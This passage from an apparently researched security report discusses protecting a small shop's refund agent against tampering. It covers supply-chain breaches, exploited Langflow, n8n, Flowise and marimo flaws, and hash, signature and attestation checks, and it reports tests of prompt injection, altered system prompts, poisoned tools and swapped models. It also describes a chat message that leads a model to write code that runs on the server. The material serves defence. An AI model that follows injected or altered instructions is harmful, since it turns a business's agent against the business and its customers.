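In another October breach, the attacker did change what customers ran. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes applications' requests to AI models. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The exposed key led to the theft of three access tokens and to a compromised version of LiteLLM, which the project's own release system published on 21 October. Anyone who installed that version was sending their agents' requests to the models through compromised code.

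The breach at Defang, a deployment service, shows how a supplier's own permissions can expose its customers. Defang (2026) explained that an application its developers used for testing had more permissions than it needed. On 12 November an attacker acting as that application submitted code and labelled it a release. Because of that label, Defang's production system ran the code, which copied the company's credentials. Some of those credentials also worked on customers' repositories and cloud accounts. Defang confirmed the theft 11 days later.

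Customers can limit what such a breach exposes by marking keys as sensitive. After an incident in April 2026, the web host Vercel reported that the compromised variables were those not marked as sensitive, which its system could decrypt. Marking a key takes little effort, but staff can't look it up later and may have to issue a new one.

### Cutting down the refund agent's list

Suppose the shop runs n8n on a rented server and draws up its first complete list. The entries below are invented, but none would be unusual in a small company.

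| Who or what | What they can change now | What they can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who built the agent | The draft and the live version | The draft only |
| Customer-service manager | The draft and the live version | Publishes drafts after review, but cannot edit them |
| Two colleagues in marketing | Every workflow on the server | Their own workflows |
| Script that counts refunds each night | Everything, through a permanent key | Nothing: it has a read-only key that expires each day |
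| Nine people with access to the shared folder | The returns policy | Nothing, except for the manager |
| Server administrator | Everything, including the database and the encryption key | The same, but through a personal account that opens for a few hours on request |
| Hosting company and n8n's developers | The server, and the software through its updates | The same |

The marketing colleagues, the script and the shared folder are the easiest to deal with. None of them needed the access, so the shop loses only the hour or two it takes to change the settings. A flaw in the server's software could still add a stranger to the list, and only patching and isolation can deal with that.

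If editing and publishing are separate rights held by different people, no one can change the live agent alone. This would have helped at Defang, where an application that could submit code could also label it a release. However, corrections take longer, because a mistake the builder notices on Friday evening stays live until the manager publishes the fix. The shop can appoint a deputy who can also publish, and add that person to the list. It can also let any employee switch the agent off. If the platform's roles can't separate the two rights, the shop can run one installation for drafts and another for live work, but it then has two servers to pay for and patch.

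Here the manager is also the second person who approves each change. The manager must not be able to edit the draft, or one person could again both make and approve a change. Reviewing ten changes a month at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours. A reviewer would easily spot a raised refund limit, but wording is harder to judge, as xAI's harmless-looking instruction to keep replies engaging showed in July 2025. Edits made directly in the database also bypass approval, so the server administrator's access remains the largest risk on the list.

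The breach at Zeabur, a small hosting platform, is a strong argument for short-lived credentials. According to *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026), Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired and had not changed since January 2024. Staff overlooked them when replacing other credentials after a breach in August 2026. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million variable records from 321,810 accounts. If those credentials leaked in August, as the sequence suggests, a one-day limit would have made them useless by October.

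Short-lived credentials need a service that issues new ones, and refunds stop when that service fails. If a payment provider offers only permanent keys, the shop can restrict what the key may do and replace it on a fixed date. Expiry does not protect against someone who can edit the live workflow, because the platform gives the altered agent a new credential on every run. An intruder who is still inside the supplier's systems can also collect each new key as it arrives.

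A limit of €100 per refund at the payment provider, if the provider offers one, holds in both cases. Staff would have to make larger refunds by hand, which the shop's rules already require. The limit would not stop a series of smaller refunds, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds. On a busy day after a faulty delivery, that could leave honest customers waiting until the next morning.

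## Patching and isolating self-hosted builders and notebooks

Even if the shop cuts the refund agent's access list to a few trusted people, a flaw in the server's software can let a stranger in. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, meaning an outsider can run programs on the server. On an n8n server, the outsider could take the encryption key, decrypt the payment credentials and edit the agent's prompt directly in the database.

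Attackers exploited flaws of this kind throughout 2026, most visibly in the open-source builder Langflow, whose vulnerability reports go to IBM. They stole keys, installed malware and searched for further targets. No published account of these attacks shows an intruder rewriting a deployed agent.

### The record, flaw by flaw

The table lists each flaw by its CVE number, a public identifier. The KEV catalog in the last column is CISA's list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. Langflow calls its workflows "flows", and a flow can be an agent.

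| Flaw | Class | Account needed | Control gained | Fixed in | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow CVE-2025-3248 | Missing login check | No | Running code on the server | 1.3.0 | KEV since 5 May 2025 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-34046 | Missing ownership check | Yes | Reading, changing and deleting other users' flows | 1.5.1 | Not on VulnCheck's August 2026 list |
| Langflow CVE-2026-33497 | Access to files outside the intended folder | No | Reading files, including the key that signs logins | 1.7.1 | Attacks since August 2026; not in KEV |
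| Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | No | Running code on the server | 1.9.0 | First attempt after about 20 hours; KEV since 25 March 2026 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-55255 | Missing ownership check | Yes | Running other users' flows with their credentials | 1.9.1 | KEV since 7 July 2026 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | No | Running code on the server | After 1.10.0 | KEV since 4 August 2026 |
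| Langflow CVE-2026-93680 | Faulty login check | No | Getting past security restrictions | 1.13.0 | No reports by 3 November 2026 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-110186 | Code injection | No | Running code on the server | 1.13.0 | No reports by 3 November 2026 |
| n8n CVE-2026-21858 | Faulty input check | No | Reading server files, which can lead to full control | 1.121.0 | None confirmed at disclosure |
| n8n CVE-2026-25049 | Escape from a restricted code environment | Yes | Running commands on the server | 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 | None confirmed at disclosure |
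| Flowise CVE-2026-70477 | Prompt injection leading to code injection | No | Running code on the server | 3.1.3 | None confirmed |
| marimo CVE-2026-39987 | Missing login check | No | A command line on the server | 0.23.0 | First attempt after less than 10 hours |

Langflow operators need version 1.13.0. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8 has the two critical flaws that IBM announced on 28 October 2026, and IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0, so operators who installed the newest release in the 1.12 series are still vulnerable.

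KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reported no known attacks through the two flaws as of 3 November. But Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools, already had a module for the faulty login check. The module lists the tools that a Langflow server offers, without running code on the server. That list could still help an intruder choose which servers to target further.

The KEV catalog contained six Langflow flaws on 30 October. Four are in the table, and the others are CVE-2025-34291 and CVE-2026-0770. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has a longer list. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, counts 12 exploited Langflow flaws, 11 of which VulnCheck added to its list in 2026.

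CISA added CVE-2026-9198 to its KEV list on the same day as VulnCheck and CVE-2026-33017 six days later, but it took 118 days longer than VulnCheck to add CVE-2025-34291 and 157 days longer to add CVE-2026-0770. An operator who waits for CISA's KEV entry before patching could therefore be months late.

### n8n, Flowise and marimo

n8n, the refund agent's platform, has had similar problems. CVE-2026-21858, which the security company Cyera disclosed in January 2026, let an outsider read files on an n8n server, including those needed to forge an administrator's login. The attack worked only on servers with a certain kind of public form. CVE-2026-25049, disclosed in February, let anyone who could edit workflows run commands on the server. It bypassed the fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-68613, which CISA added to the KEV catalog in March.

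Another n8n flaw, CVE-2026-72772, lets an attacker take over a user's account through a login feature for embedded copies of n8n. Torres (2026) reports in *n8n n8n* that VulnCheck listed it as exploited on 7 December 2026, though CISA had not. Versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 are not affected. The listing has no details of the attacks. Someone who took over the account of the refund agent's builder could edit the agent through the normal interface, without running any code on the server.

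In Flowise, another drag-and-drop builder, a chat message could be enough to take over the server. The flaw affected chatbots that answer questions about spreadsheets by having the model write a short program. A malicious message could make the model write a harmful program that would get past Flowise's filter and run on the server, according to the original advisory from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026). Wiz's *CVE-2026-70477* credits the discovery to Dre Cura of TrendAI Research and gives a severity of 9.5 out of 10. Version 3.1.3 fixes the flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail*.

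This prompt injection could give the attacker control of the server and the stored configuration of every agent on it.

The notebook marimo had a simpler fault. One of its connections opened a command line on the server without checking whether the visitor had logged in (GCVE, 2026). The security company Sysdig saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Marimo RCE Flaw Exploited Within Hours of Disclosure*. One intruder stole credentials in less than three minutes.

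### What intruders did once inside

Most of the detailed evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers leave open to attack. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes Langflow decoys that the company started within hours of the 17 March 2026 advisory. The first attack attempt came about 20 hours after the advisory. No attack code was public at the time, so the attackers had probably worked from the advisory's description.

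The earliest visitors only checked whether the flaw could be exploited. Others listed files and tried to install a second program. Just under 25 hours after the advisory, one intruder copied the server's environment variables, including keys and passwords. The same intruder searched for database files and read files containing application secrets.

Sysdig reports only theft, but that intruder could probably have changed the agents too. Langflow keeps its flows in a database, and someone who can run code as Langflow can usually write to that database as well as read it.

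Reiter and colleagues followed two intruders for longer. The first broke into a decoy on 20 May, installed a remote-access program, and ran a tool that collected credentials in about 20 seconds. The second entered another decoy in April and began mining cryptocurrency there in late May. In June this intruder switched off the server's audit service, ran a flow with a scanning tool to look for other targets, and moved on to another machine. Reiter and colleagues conclude that both intruders probably wanted money.

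The case closest to redirection took place on 25 June. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who obtained a list of flows from an exposed server. About twenty seconds later, the intruder tried to run flows from the list with a message asking for their keys. Had this worked, the intruder would have misused other people's agents through their normal input, without changing their instructions.

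The same intruder put far more effort into CVE-2026-33017, trying repeatedly to install a second program that never arrived. Clark's explanation is that this flaw takes less work to exploit. It requires only a connection to the server, while CVE-2026-55255, despite its higher severity score (9.9 against 9.3), requires a logged-in user and the identifier of someone else's flow.

Later attacks were similar. SecurityWeek reported that VulnCheck saw more than 360 attempts to exploit another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, and that the attackers looked for environment variables, secret keys and remote logins.

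A thief can easily sell or use stolen keys without understanding the victim's business. To profit from the refund agent, an intruder would have to read its workflow, change the rules and collect the refunds without alarming the shop. That may explain why attackers who break into servers in bulk take the keys and leave the agents alone. This is little reassurance to a company that someone has a particular reason to target.

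### The limits of decoys and scans

A decoy can show how soon attacks begin, which flaws attackers use and what they take. It is much less likely to show redirection, because it normally has no customers and no agent doing real work. For example, an attacker who planned to steal from a shop through its refund agent would find no such agent on the decoy.

The researchers could also have missed a small edit, because their timelines consist mainly of commands, network connections and installed programs. Neither Sysdig nor Reiter and colleagues describe comparing the stored flows before and after an intrusion. Part of the record is also missing for the decoy where the second intruder switched off auditing. Companies that suffer a real break-in rarely publish this much detail, so the lack of reported rewrites is weak evidence that none happened.

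Scans find servers that respond to requests from the internet, but they can't show what an intruder did inside them. The published figures also count different things.

| Product and figure | Unit counted | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| n8n: about 100,000 | Servers that Cyera estimated to be affected by CVE-2026-21858 | An estimate, not a direct count |
| n8n: about 26,500 | Hosts on which the scanning company Censys recognised n8n in January 2026 | Includes patched servers |
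| n8n: about 105,000, then under 60,000 a few days later | Internet addresses where Shadowserver, a non-profit scanning group, found a version affected by CVE-2026-21858 | Many may have had no vulnerable form |
| Langflow: hundreds | Vulnerable hosts that VulnCheck found online | No exact number |
| Langflow: about 7,000 | Servers under attack through CVE-2026-33017, according to Clark | No method given |
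| Langflow: 275 | Addresses that sent attack requests for CVE-2026-33497 | Counts sources of attacks, not victims |
| Langflow: more than 15,000 | Successful attacks on VulnCheck's decoys | Counts attacks, so one decoy can appear many times |
| marimo: tens to hundreds | Servers that may have remained exposed | A rough range |

Censys counted fewer n8n hosts in total than Shadowserver counted as vulnerable, so at least one method must have missed servers or counted some more than once. The drop in Shadowserver's count suggests that many owners patched or disconnected their servers within days, though changes in what the scan could reach may explain part of it.

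The count of 275 addresses comes from CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), which covers 19 to 31 August. There may be fewer attackers than addresses. In March, Sysdig saw four addresses send identical code within about 35 minutes and concluded that one operator was probably behind all four. The marimo range comes from *Root in One Request* (Raj, Kennedy and Staicu, 2026).

None of these figures gives the number of agents at risk, because a server may hold fifty agents or a single abandoned experiment, and the two look the same in a scan.

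### Why the flaws keep coming back

Self-hosted builders and notebooks are designed to run code that users write. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on Langflow's custom components explains that the product lets users add their own Python code, and notebooks such as Jupyter exist to run code. An outsider who can run code in an ordinary web application has found a serious fault, but workflow builders offer this ability as a feature, so every check on who may use it has to work.

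Langflow's developers have repeatedly missed ways around their restrictions on custom code. An administrator can restrict custom code to administrators, and the part of Langflow made for custom components enforced that rule. But IBM found that another part, which builds flows, accepted the same code from ordinary users. A stricter setting is meant to block all unapproved components, but according to IBM, it could also be bypassed.

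Langflow's public playground, which lets visitors try a flow through a link without an account, has been hard to repair. CVE-2026-33017 was in this feature. Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another way to run code through it, which the developers closed in version 1.9.2. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) reports that versions up to 1.10.1 were still vulnerable because a list of forbidden components left out several that can run code.

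Flowise also relied on a list of forbidden code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70470* (2026) explains that disguised code could pass the filter, which reopened two flaws that Flowise had already patched. Such a list fails whenever its author overlooks one item, and the same instruction can be written in many ways. Removing the feature, or running the code where it can do little harm, is more dependable.

Before version 1.13, Langflow enabled automatic login by default, which gave every visitor administrator access without a password. A note in the code warned that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". Someone who tried Langflow on a laptop and later moved the same installation to a public server could easily have missed the warning. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records this default login as a separate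 flaw with a severity of 9.8.

The number of published flaws also reflects how hard people are now looking for them. On 29 October IBM published records for 29 Langflow flaws beyond the four in its bulletin. A product with few published flaws may have had less scrutiny, so switching to such a product would not necessarily help.

Some of the flaws would have let an outsider or an ordinary user change agents without running any code. CVE-2026-34046 let any logged-in Langflow user change the logic of other people's flows, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34046* (2026). The flaw was present when the operator had switched off automatic login, which is the safer setting. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on the Model Context Protocol warns of flaws that could allow "unsafe configuration changes". Neither source reports that anyone used these flaws to redirect an agent.

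### Close the server to the public, then require a login

The quickest protection is to use a firewall rule or a virtual private network (VPN) to keep strangers from reaching the server. Either takes minutes to hours to set up and also helps against flaws that nobody has published yet. A VPN adds some inconvenience because employees have to connect to it before they can edit a workflow.

The shop's refund agent picks up its work from a mailbox, so customers never need to contact the n8n server. Other agents need a public entrance, such as a web form or a chat window. A proxy, a server that stands in front of the agent's server and passes on only chosen requests, can expose that entrance and hide the editor. A proxy would not have stopped the attack on n8n's public forms or the malicious messages to Flowise chatbots, because both came through the public entrance. Until a patch is ready, the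 operator has to switch off the affected form or chatbot.

An attack can also reach a private server through an employee's browser. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CVE-2025-34291 in Langflow was an origin validation error, meaning the server did not properly check which website a request came from. If an employee with access opens a malicious page, the browser may pass the attacker's request to a server the attacker could not contact directly.

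Next, the operator should require every visitor to log in. In Langflow, this means turning off automatic login, then testing the change from a browser with no saved session. IBM's bulletin does not state whether servers with automatic login off are safe from the October flaws, so the operator still needs to upgrade.

Requiring a login keeps out strangers but doesn't protect users from each other. Four of the flaws in IBM's bulletin and in the table above (CVE-2026-34046, CVE-2026-55255, CVE-2026-110193 and CVE-2026-25049) require only an ordinary account or permission to edit workflows, so one stolen password can put everyone's agents at risk. If several departments share a server, separate installations limit the damage, though someone has to patch each one. That extra work is probably worthwhile for the finance department's agents, but probably not for a collection of experiments.

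### A two-week patching deadline and a 20-hour attack

Many organisations give staff a fixed number of days to install a critical patch. Under a two-week deadline, a publicly reachable Langflow server could have stayed vulnerable for 316 hours after the first attack on Sysdig's decoys. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days. CISA set a three-week deadline for CVE-2025-3248, although attackers had already exploited the flaw when CISA added it to the catalog.

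GitHub published the Langflow advisory at 20:05 UTC on a Tuesday, and the first attack came 20 hours later. An administrator in Berlin would probably have seen the advisory on Wednesday morning, which left about one working day to patch before the attack at about five o'clock that afternoon.

The 20-hour figure is the time until someone first attacked one of Sysdig's decoys, and in the first 48 hours the attacks came from only six addresses. Most vulnerable servers may have gone untouched for longer, but some may have been attacked sooner, since Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory appeared.

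Other flaws take much longer to attract attackers. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports that the flaw became public in January 2026, and VulnCheck first saw attacks on it about eight months later. A two-week patching deadline would have been ample in that case, but nobody knows when a flaw is disclosed how soon attackers will use it.

A sensible deadline for patching therefore depends on who can reach the server. If strangers can reach it and the flaw requires no account, the operator should disconnect it the same day and reconnect it after the upgrade. Two weeks is a reasonable limit for a server behind a VPN with a few trusted users. These deadlines only work if someone reads the advisories every working day, which is a burden for a small shop and a good reason to keep the server off the public internet permanently.

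Automatic updates could install a patch within the 20 hours, but they can also install a compromised release. A company that installed every new release of LiteLLM immediately would have received the compromised version in October. Disconnecting the system first gives the operator time to check a release before installing it.

A hurried upgrade can also destroy agents. For Langflow 1.13.0, The Hacker News advises operators to back up the database, secret key and uploaded files. Anyone who has used automatic login has to prepare the existing account for a password before upgrading. An operator locked out afterwards should not delete and reinstall Langflow, because that can permanently remove the flows.

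CrowdSec tells operators who upgrade Langflow to fix CVE-2026-33497 to also replace the key that signs its logins. The flaw exposed this key, and an attacker who copied it could keep forging logins after the upgrade.

### Isolate the code and move the credentials

Patches fix only known flaws, and these products will probably have more. Isolation limits what an intruder can do with the next flaw. To isolate users' code, the operator runs it in a separate container or virtual machine with no access to the platform's database, the platform's encryption key or other servers on the network. Code that escapes from one workflow then can't rewrite the others.

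Restricting outgoing connections adds a second barrier. The refund agent needs to reach its order database, the payment provider, the mail server and the model's provider. If the firewall blocks everything else, an intruder can't easily download a second program or send stolen keys to a server elsewhere. Most of the intruders on the Langflow decoys depended on such connections. When a builder adds a tool that uses a new service, the firewall will block it until someone updates the list of permitted addresses. An intruder could still send data out through a permitted service, such as email.

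Isolating customers from one another does not fix a missing ownership check such as CVE-2026-55255. Clark points out that on a hosted Langflow service with a separate environment for each customer, an attacker who exploited CVE-2026-33017 would gain access only to their own environment. An attacker who exploited CVE-2026-55255 would still reach another customer's flows, because Langflow itself would run them with that customer's credentials. An operator who serves several customers should therefore treat CVE-2026-55255 as more urgent, even though most attackers have preferred CVE-2026-33017.

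Moving credentials out of the platform takes the most work. People who build agents often put keys directly into a flow's settings or the server's environment variables, which is where the intruders looked first. A secrets manager, a separate service that hands out keys on request, can keep them off the server's disk and record each request. An intruder who controls the platform can still request any key the agent may use, but can no longer copy every key at once, and the operator can cut off the platform's access in one place.

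If the server was open to the internet while it had one of these flaws, KIberblick advises treating its stored keys as stolen and replacing them. Patching the server does not stop an intruder from using keys they have already copied. The shop could replace the payment key first, since it can move money, and the key for a test model later.

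## Checking that an agent runs its approved configuration

Replacing stolen keys does not undo an intruder's edits. After an upgrade and new credentials, the shop's refund agent could still have an altered limit. To find out, someone has to compare the agent's current settings with its approved configuration, the version the shop reviewed and accepted. A person can do this by eye once for one agent, but checking before every refund takes a program, and the program needs a reference copy the intruder couldn't have changed.

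### From an export to a signed reference

The shop first exports the refund agent from n8n as a file in JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each setting with its value. It has to export the published version, because live runs don't use the draft. The file names the credentials each step uses but doesn't contain the keys themselves, unless the builder typed a key directly into a step. It also lacks the returns policy, which is in a shared folder, so the shop computes a hash of that document and adds the hash to the file.

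Next, a program rewrites the export in a fixed format. It puts the settings in alphabetical order, removes spaces and line breaks that carry no meaning, and drops items that change without affecting the agent, such as the time of the last save. Much shortened, the result looks like this:

```
{"model":"model-a","returns_policy":"(hash of the file)","system_prompt":"Refund up to €100.","tools":["email","orders","refunds"]}
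```

The customer-service manager, who already approves drafts before publication, reviews this text as well as the n8n canvas. The canvas shows the workflow as boxes and arrows, so a reviewer may have to click several times to find a changed tool address.

Once the manager accepts the text, the program computes its hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for text of any length. If someone later changes a single digit, such as turning €100 into €900, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the shop also keeps the approved text to compare line by line with the current version.

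The manager signs the hash together with the agent's name and a version number. Signing requires a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The private key belongs on a device that the n8n server can't reach, such as a hardware token. The shop stores the text, the hash and the signature in a place outside n8n that the n8n server can't write to.

The comparison happens before each run. When a refund email arrives, a small program on a second machine fetches the published workflow with a read-only key, converts it to the same fixed format and computes its hash. If the hash matches the reference, the program starts the workflow. If the limit has changed to €900, the hashes differ, so the program holds the email and messages the manager.

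This adds a second machine that can fail, and refunds stop when it does. A shop that can't accept those outages could check every ten minutes instead, but an altered agent could then run for up to ten minutes. Even a check before each run leaves a short gap in which the workflow could be changed, because n8n loads it again after the check.

On AgentCore, where a single call can override the stored prompt, the program has to compare the call as well as the stored definition.

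### Why an unchanged agent can fail the check

A hash changes with any difference in the text, including differences that don't affect how the agent runs. The order of settings doesn't matter in JSON, so two exports of the same agent can list them differently. A new save time also changes the hash, as does moving a box on the n8n canvas, because the export records each box's position.

| What happens | Hash of the raw export | Hash of the fixed format |
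|---|---|---|
| Someone changes €100 to €900 | Changes | Changes |
| n8n writes the settings in another order | Changes | Stays the same |
| Someone saves the workflow without editing it | Changes | Stays the same if the format drops save times |
| Someone moves a box on the canvas | Changes | Stays the same if the format drops positions |
| The export lists the tools in another order | Changes | Stays the same only if the format sorts that list |
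| Someone replaces the returns policy | Stays the same | Changes, because the shop added that file's hash |
| An outside server changes a tool's description | Stays the same | Stays the same |

RFC 8785 already defines a fixed format for JSON. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Safe* that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, uses it for signed "agent cards", which describe what an agent offers. The standard sorts the names of settings but leaves lists in their original order and keeps timestamps, so the shop has to decide how to handle lists and timestamps itself. It can sort the list of tools, but it must not sort a list whose order decides which step runs first.

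Prompts that include the current date cause another kind of false alarm, because their text changes every day. The shop can hash the template with the date placeholder still in it, and separately check that only a date replaces the placeholder.

An intruder can change anything the format leaves out without being noticed. Leaving out the time a workflow was saved is harmless. But n8n's general settings can name another workflow to run after an error, so an organization that left out the whole group to avoid alarms would not notice a change to that setting.

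False alarms matter most after upgrades. If a new release adds one setting to every export, a company with 50 agents gets 50 alarms at once, and staff who approve 50 harmless differences may well approve a harmful one along with them. Installing the release on a test server first helps, because staff can see what it adds and issue new references before the live upgrade.

### What a hash, a signature and attestation each stop

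If the shop stored the hash in the n8n database, someone with write access could change the limit and the hash together. If the hash were stored outside the platform, checking against it would catch a change by anyone who could edit the prompt but couldn't access the hash.

A signature removes the need for a protected store. The shop could keep the signed reference next to the workflow, because an intruder who alters either one can't produce a matching signature. But old signatures remain valid, so an intruder could restore last year's prompt along with its signature, and a checker that verifies only the signature would accept both. xAI did something similar by accident in July 2025, when an update brought discarded instructions back into use. The signature includes a version number, so a checker can reject old prompts by accepting only the latest version.

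Both methods fail against an intruder who controls the platform's server. The checker asks the server for the workflow, and a compromised server can return the approved text while running a different workflow. Attestation is meant to prevent this by producing evidence of what the agent is running at the time of the request. The reliability of that evidence depends on what produces it. If ordinary software on the server writes the report, anyone who controls the server can falsify it.

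Hardware can produce stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area called an enclave. As the program loads, the processor computes its hash and signs it with a key that the server's administrator can't read. An intruder who controls the rest of the server can stop the program but can't make an altered program look like the approved one. This protects the prompt only if the hash covers it, which it doesn't if the program reads the prompt from a database after loading.

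| Check | Intruder who can edit the prompt | Intruder who runs the server | Intruder who can edit the prompt and holds the shop's signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored outside the platform | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped, unless the intruder can also change the stored hash |
| Signed reference | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Attestation written by the server's software | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped if the key also signs the approved values |
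| Attestation signed by hardware | Stopped if the hardware measures the prompt | Stopped from passing off an altered program or a measured prompt | Not stopped if the checker accepts any version signed with the key |

A stolen signing key does the most damage in systems that rely only on signatures. A plain stored hash is safer in this case, because the key doesn't give access to where the hash is stored. The shop could combine the two by accepting a version only if it has a valid signature and appears on a list kept by someone other than the manager. Or it could require signatures from two people. Either way, a correction to the refund rules would need a second person to be available.

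Checking an agent's configuration is hardest for outsiders, because the company that runs the agent may have a reason to mislead them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of overseeing deployed AI models and finds that fifteen already rely on commercial technology. But that readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation, because a deployer can undermine attestation or lie about which model it runs.

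### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much such checks add to a model's own judgement. They simulated eight universities, each with five agents, for admissions, financial aid, the registrar, advising and contact with other universities. Each agent had its own database. Together the universities used six frameworks for building agents, but the attack trials involved only two universities and two frameworks.

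The system applies four kinds of check that can block a request. An identity check confirms that the sender has signed the request with its own key. A trust check confirms that a recognised university issued the sender's certificate, the signed document that ties the key to an organisation. Just before the model runs, attestation compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a SHA-256 hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. Policy rules then examine each use of a database. A fifth component keeps a signed log but does not block requests.

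Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks. They ran each attack in five wordings on five models, three times each, for a total of 75 trials per attack. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five models judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped. The researchers added one kind of check at a time to see what each contributed.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks (%) | Stopped with all checks (%) |
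|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 |
| Agent told to leave its role and take another office's data | 44 | 67 |
| Staff member asking for a bulk export | 96 | 81 |
| Resubmitted transaction | 15 | 75 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 100 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 52 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 100 |
| Poisoned tool | 79 | 100 |
| Unauthorised order from another university | 15 | 71 |
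| Compromised partner university | 37 | 100 |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31 | 32 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 100 |
| Certificate from the wrong university | 75 | 100 |
| Altered system prompt | 27 | 100 |
| Average | 43 | 84 |

To test prompt tampering, the researchers added a hidden instruction to the agent's system prompt. With no checks, the attack failed only when the model refused to follow the instruction, which happened in 27% of the scored trials. Comparing the hash stopped every attempt. In the model-swapping trials, the researchers replaced the approved model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It did its job normally, so every attempt succeeded unless the system compared the running model with the approved one.

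The 100% figures are unsurprising, because an altered prompt has a different hash and the program refuses any request with the wrong hash. They mostly confirm that the program works. The 27% figure is more informative, because it shows how little protection the models gave on their own. All five models are older or smaller than the best models at the end of 2026, which may refuse more often, though probably not when the change is a higher refund limit.

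The figures for attacks that no check was designed to stop rose or fell by 10 to 25 points between stages. Nguyen and Husain treat these swings as noise, including the drop from 96% to 81% for bulk exports. They tested prompt tampering and the two certificate attacks at the end of the list only without checks and with the deciding check, and inferred the remaining values. Across the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the average rose from 40% to 80%. This average depends on the mix of attacks and would have been lower if the list had included more prompt injections.

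The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but four of the five were also models under test and could grade their own work. Software errors also reduced the number of scored trials of prompt tampering without checks from 75 to 67.

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. Most of that time went to checking signatures and certificates. The 0.2 microseconds reported for attestation excludes hashing the prompt, but hashing a few pages of text takes microseconds. The agents completed 92% of 90 ordinary tasks with the checks on and 91% without them.

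Those ordinary tasks were requests such as reading a record, and none involved a legitimate edit to an agent's prompt. The experiment therefore didn't measure the false alarm rate for normal maintenance, which would account for most changes to the shop's refund agent.

The simulation ran in one process on one computer. The system checked an agent's configuration only when a request first entered the network of universities, and did not check the agents that the request reached later. A company with a front-desk agent that passes work to a payments agent would need a separate check at the payments agent. Nguyen and Husain also did not measure the computer, its operating system or the agent's program files, so an intruder who controls the computer can report the approved values and run something else.

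The tool check was also narrow, covering a single web-search tool and comparing only the names of its module and function. An edit to the function's code that kept both names would presumably have passed. Comparing hashes of the tool's code would catch such an edit.

Nguyen and Husain also released a package for use between organisations, which the trials did not test. The calling agent's organisation records the approved model, tools and prompt hash in the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. If the shop's refund agent asked a courier's agent about a lost parcel, the courier could refuse the request when the report didn't match the token. The courier still has to trust the shop's server, because that server writes the report.

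### Hashing tools and testing the model

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) begins with agents that gain tools after approval. In one example, an agent certified to write and test code later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's program file hasn't changed, so its hash stays the same and the certificate remains valid under existing schemes.

Zhou's remedy is to put a hash of the agent's tools in the certificate. Each tool *i* has a name *n*ᵢ, a version *v*ᵢ, a hash of its code *h*ᵢ and a set of permissions *P*ᵢ. The issuer computes

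*H* = SHA-256(canonical{(*n*₁, *v*₁, *h*₁, *P*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *v*ₖ, *h*ₖ, *P*ₖ)}),

where "canonical" means that the list is in a fixed format. When the agent asks to use a credential, the verifier computes *H* again from the tools the agent has now and refuses if the result differs. It also checks who issued the certificate, how sensitive a credential the agent may use, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. The basic version takes about 97 microseconds. A version that hides the full tool list from outsiders takes 13.8 milliseconds.

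For the refund agent, this check would catch an added fourth tool or a wider permission on the refund tool. But the payment provider doesn't publish its code, and for closed tools Zhou hashes only the public description (name, version and request format). If the provider changes how the tool works without changing that description, the hash stays the same. The check also misses a poisoned memory, because Zhou deliberately leaves out conversation history, memories and preferences so that each conversation doesn't cancel the certificate.

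The model presents a similar difficulty, because the configuration usually contains only its name. Zhou suggests replaying some requests and comparing the answers with the recorded ones. If a substitute model answers a share *ε* of requests detectably differently, it passes *n* randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. An operator who wants to be wrong at most a fraction *α* of the time can then conclude that

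*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

With *α* at 5% and 100 successful checks, *ε* is at most about 3%. A substitute that misbehaves on one request in 10,000 would almost certainly pass. Genuine models also vary from one run to the next. Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in reproducibility among nine models from seven providers, so replay works much better for some models than for others.

### Authenticated prompts and proof that a guardrail ran

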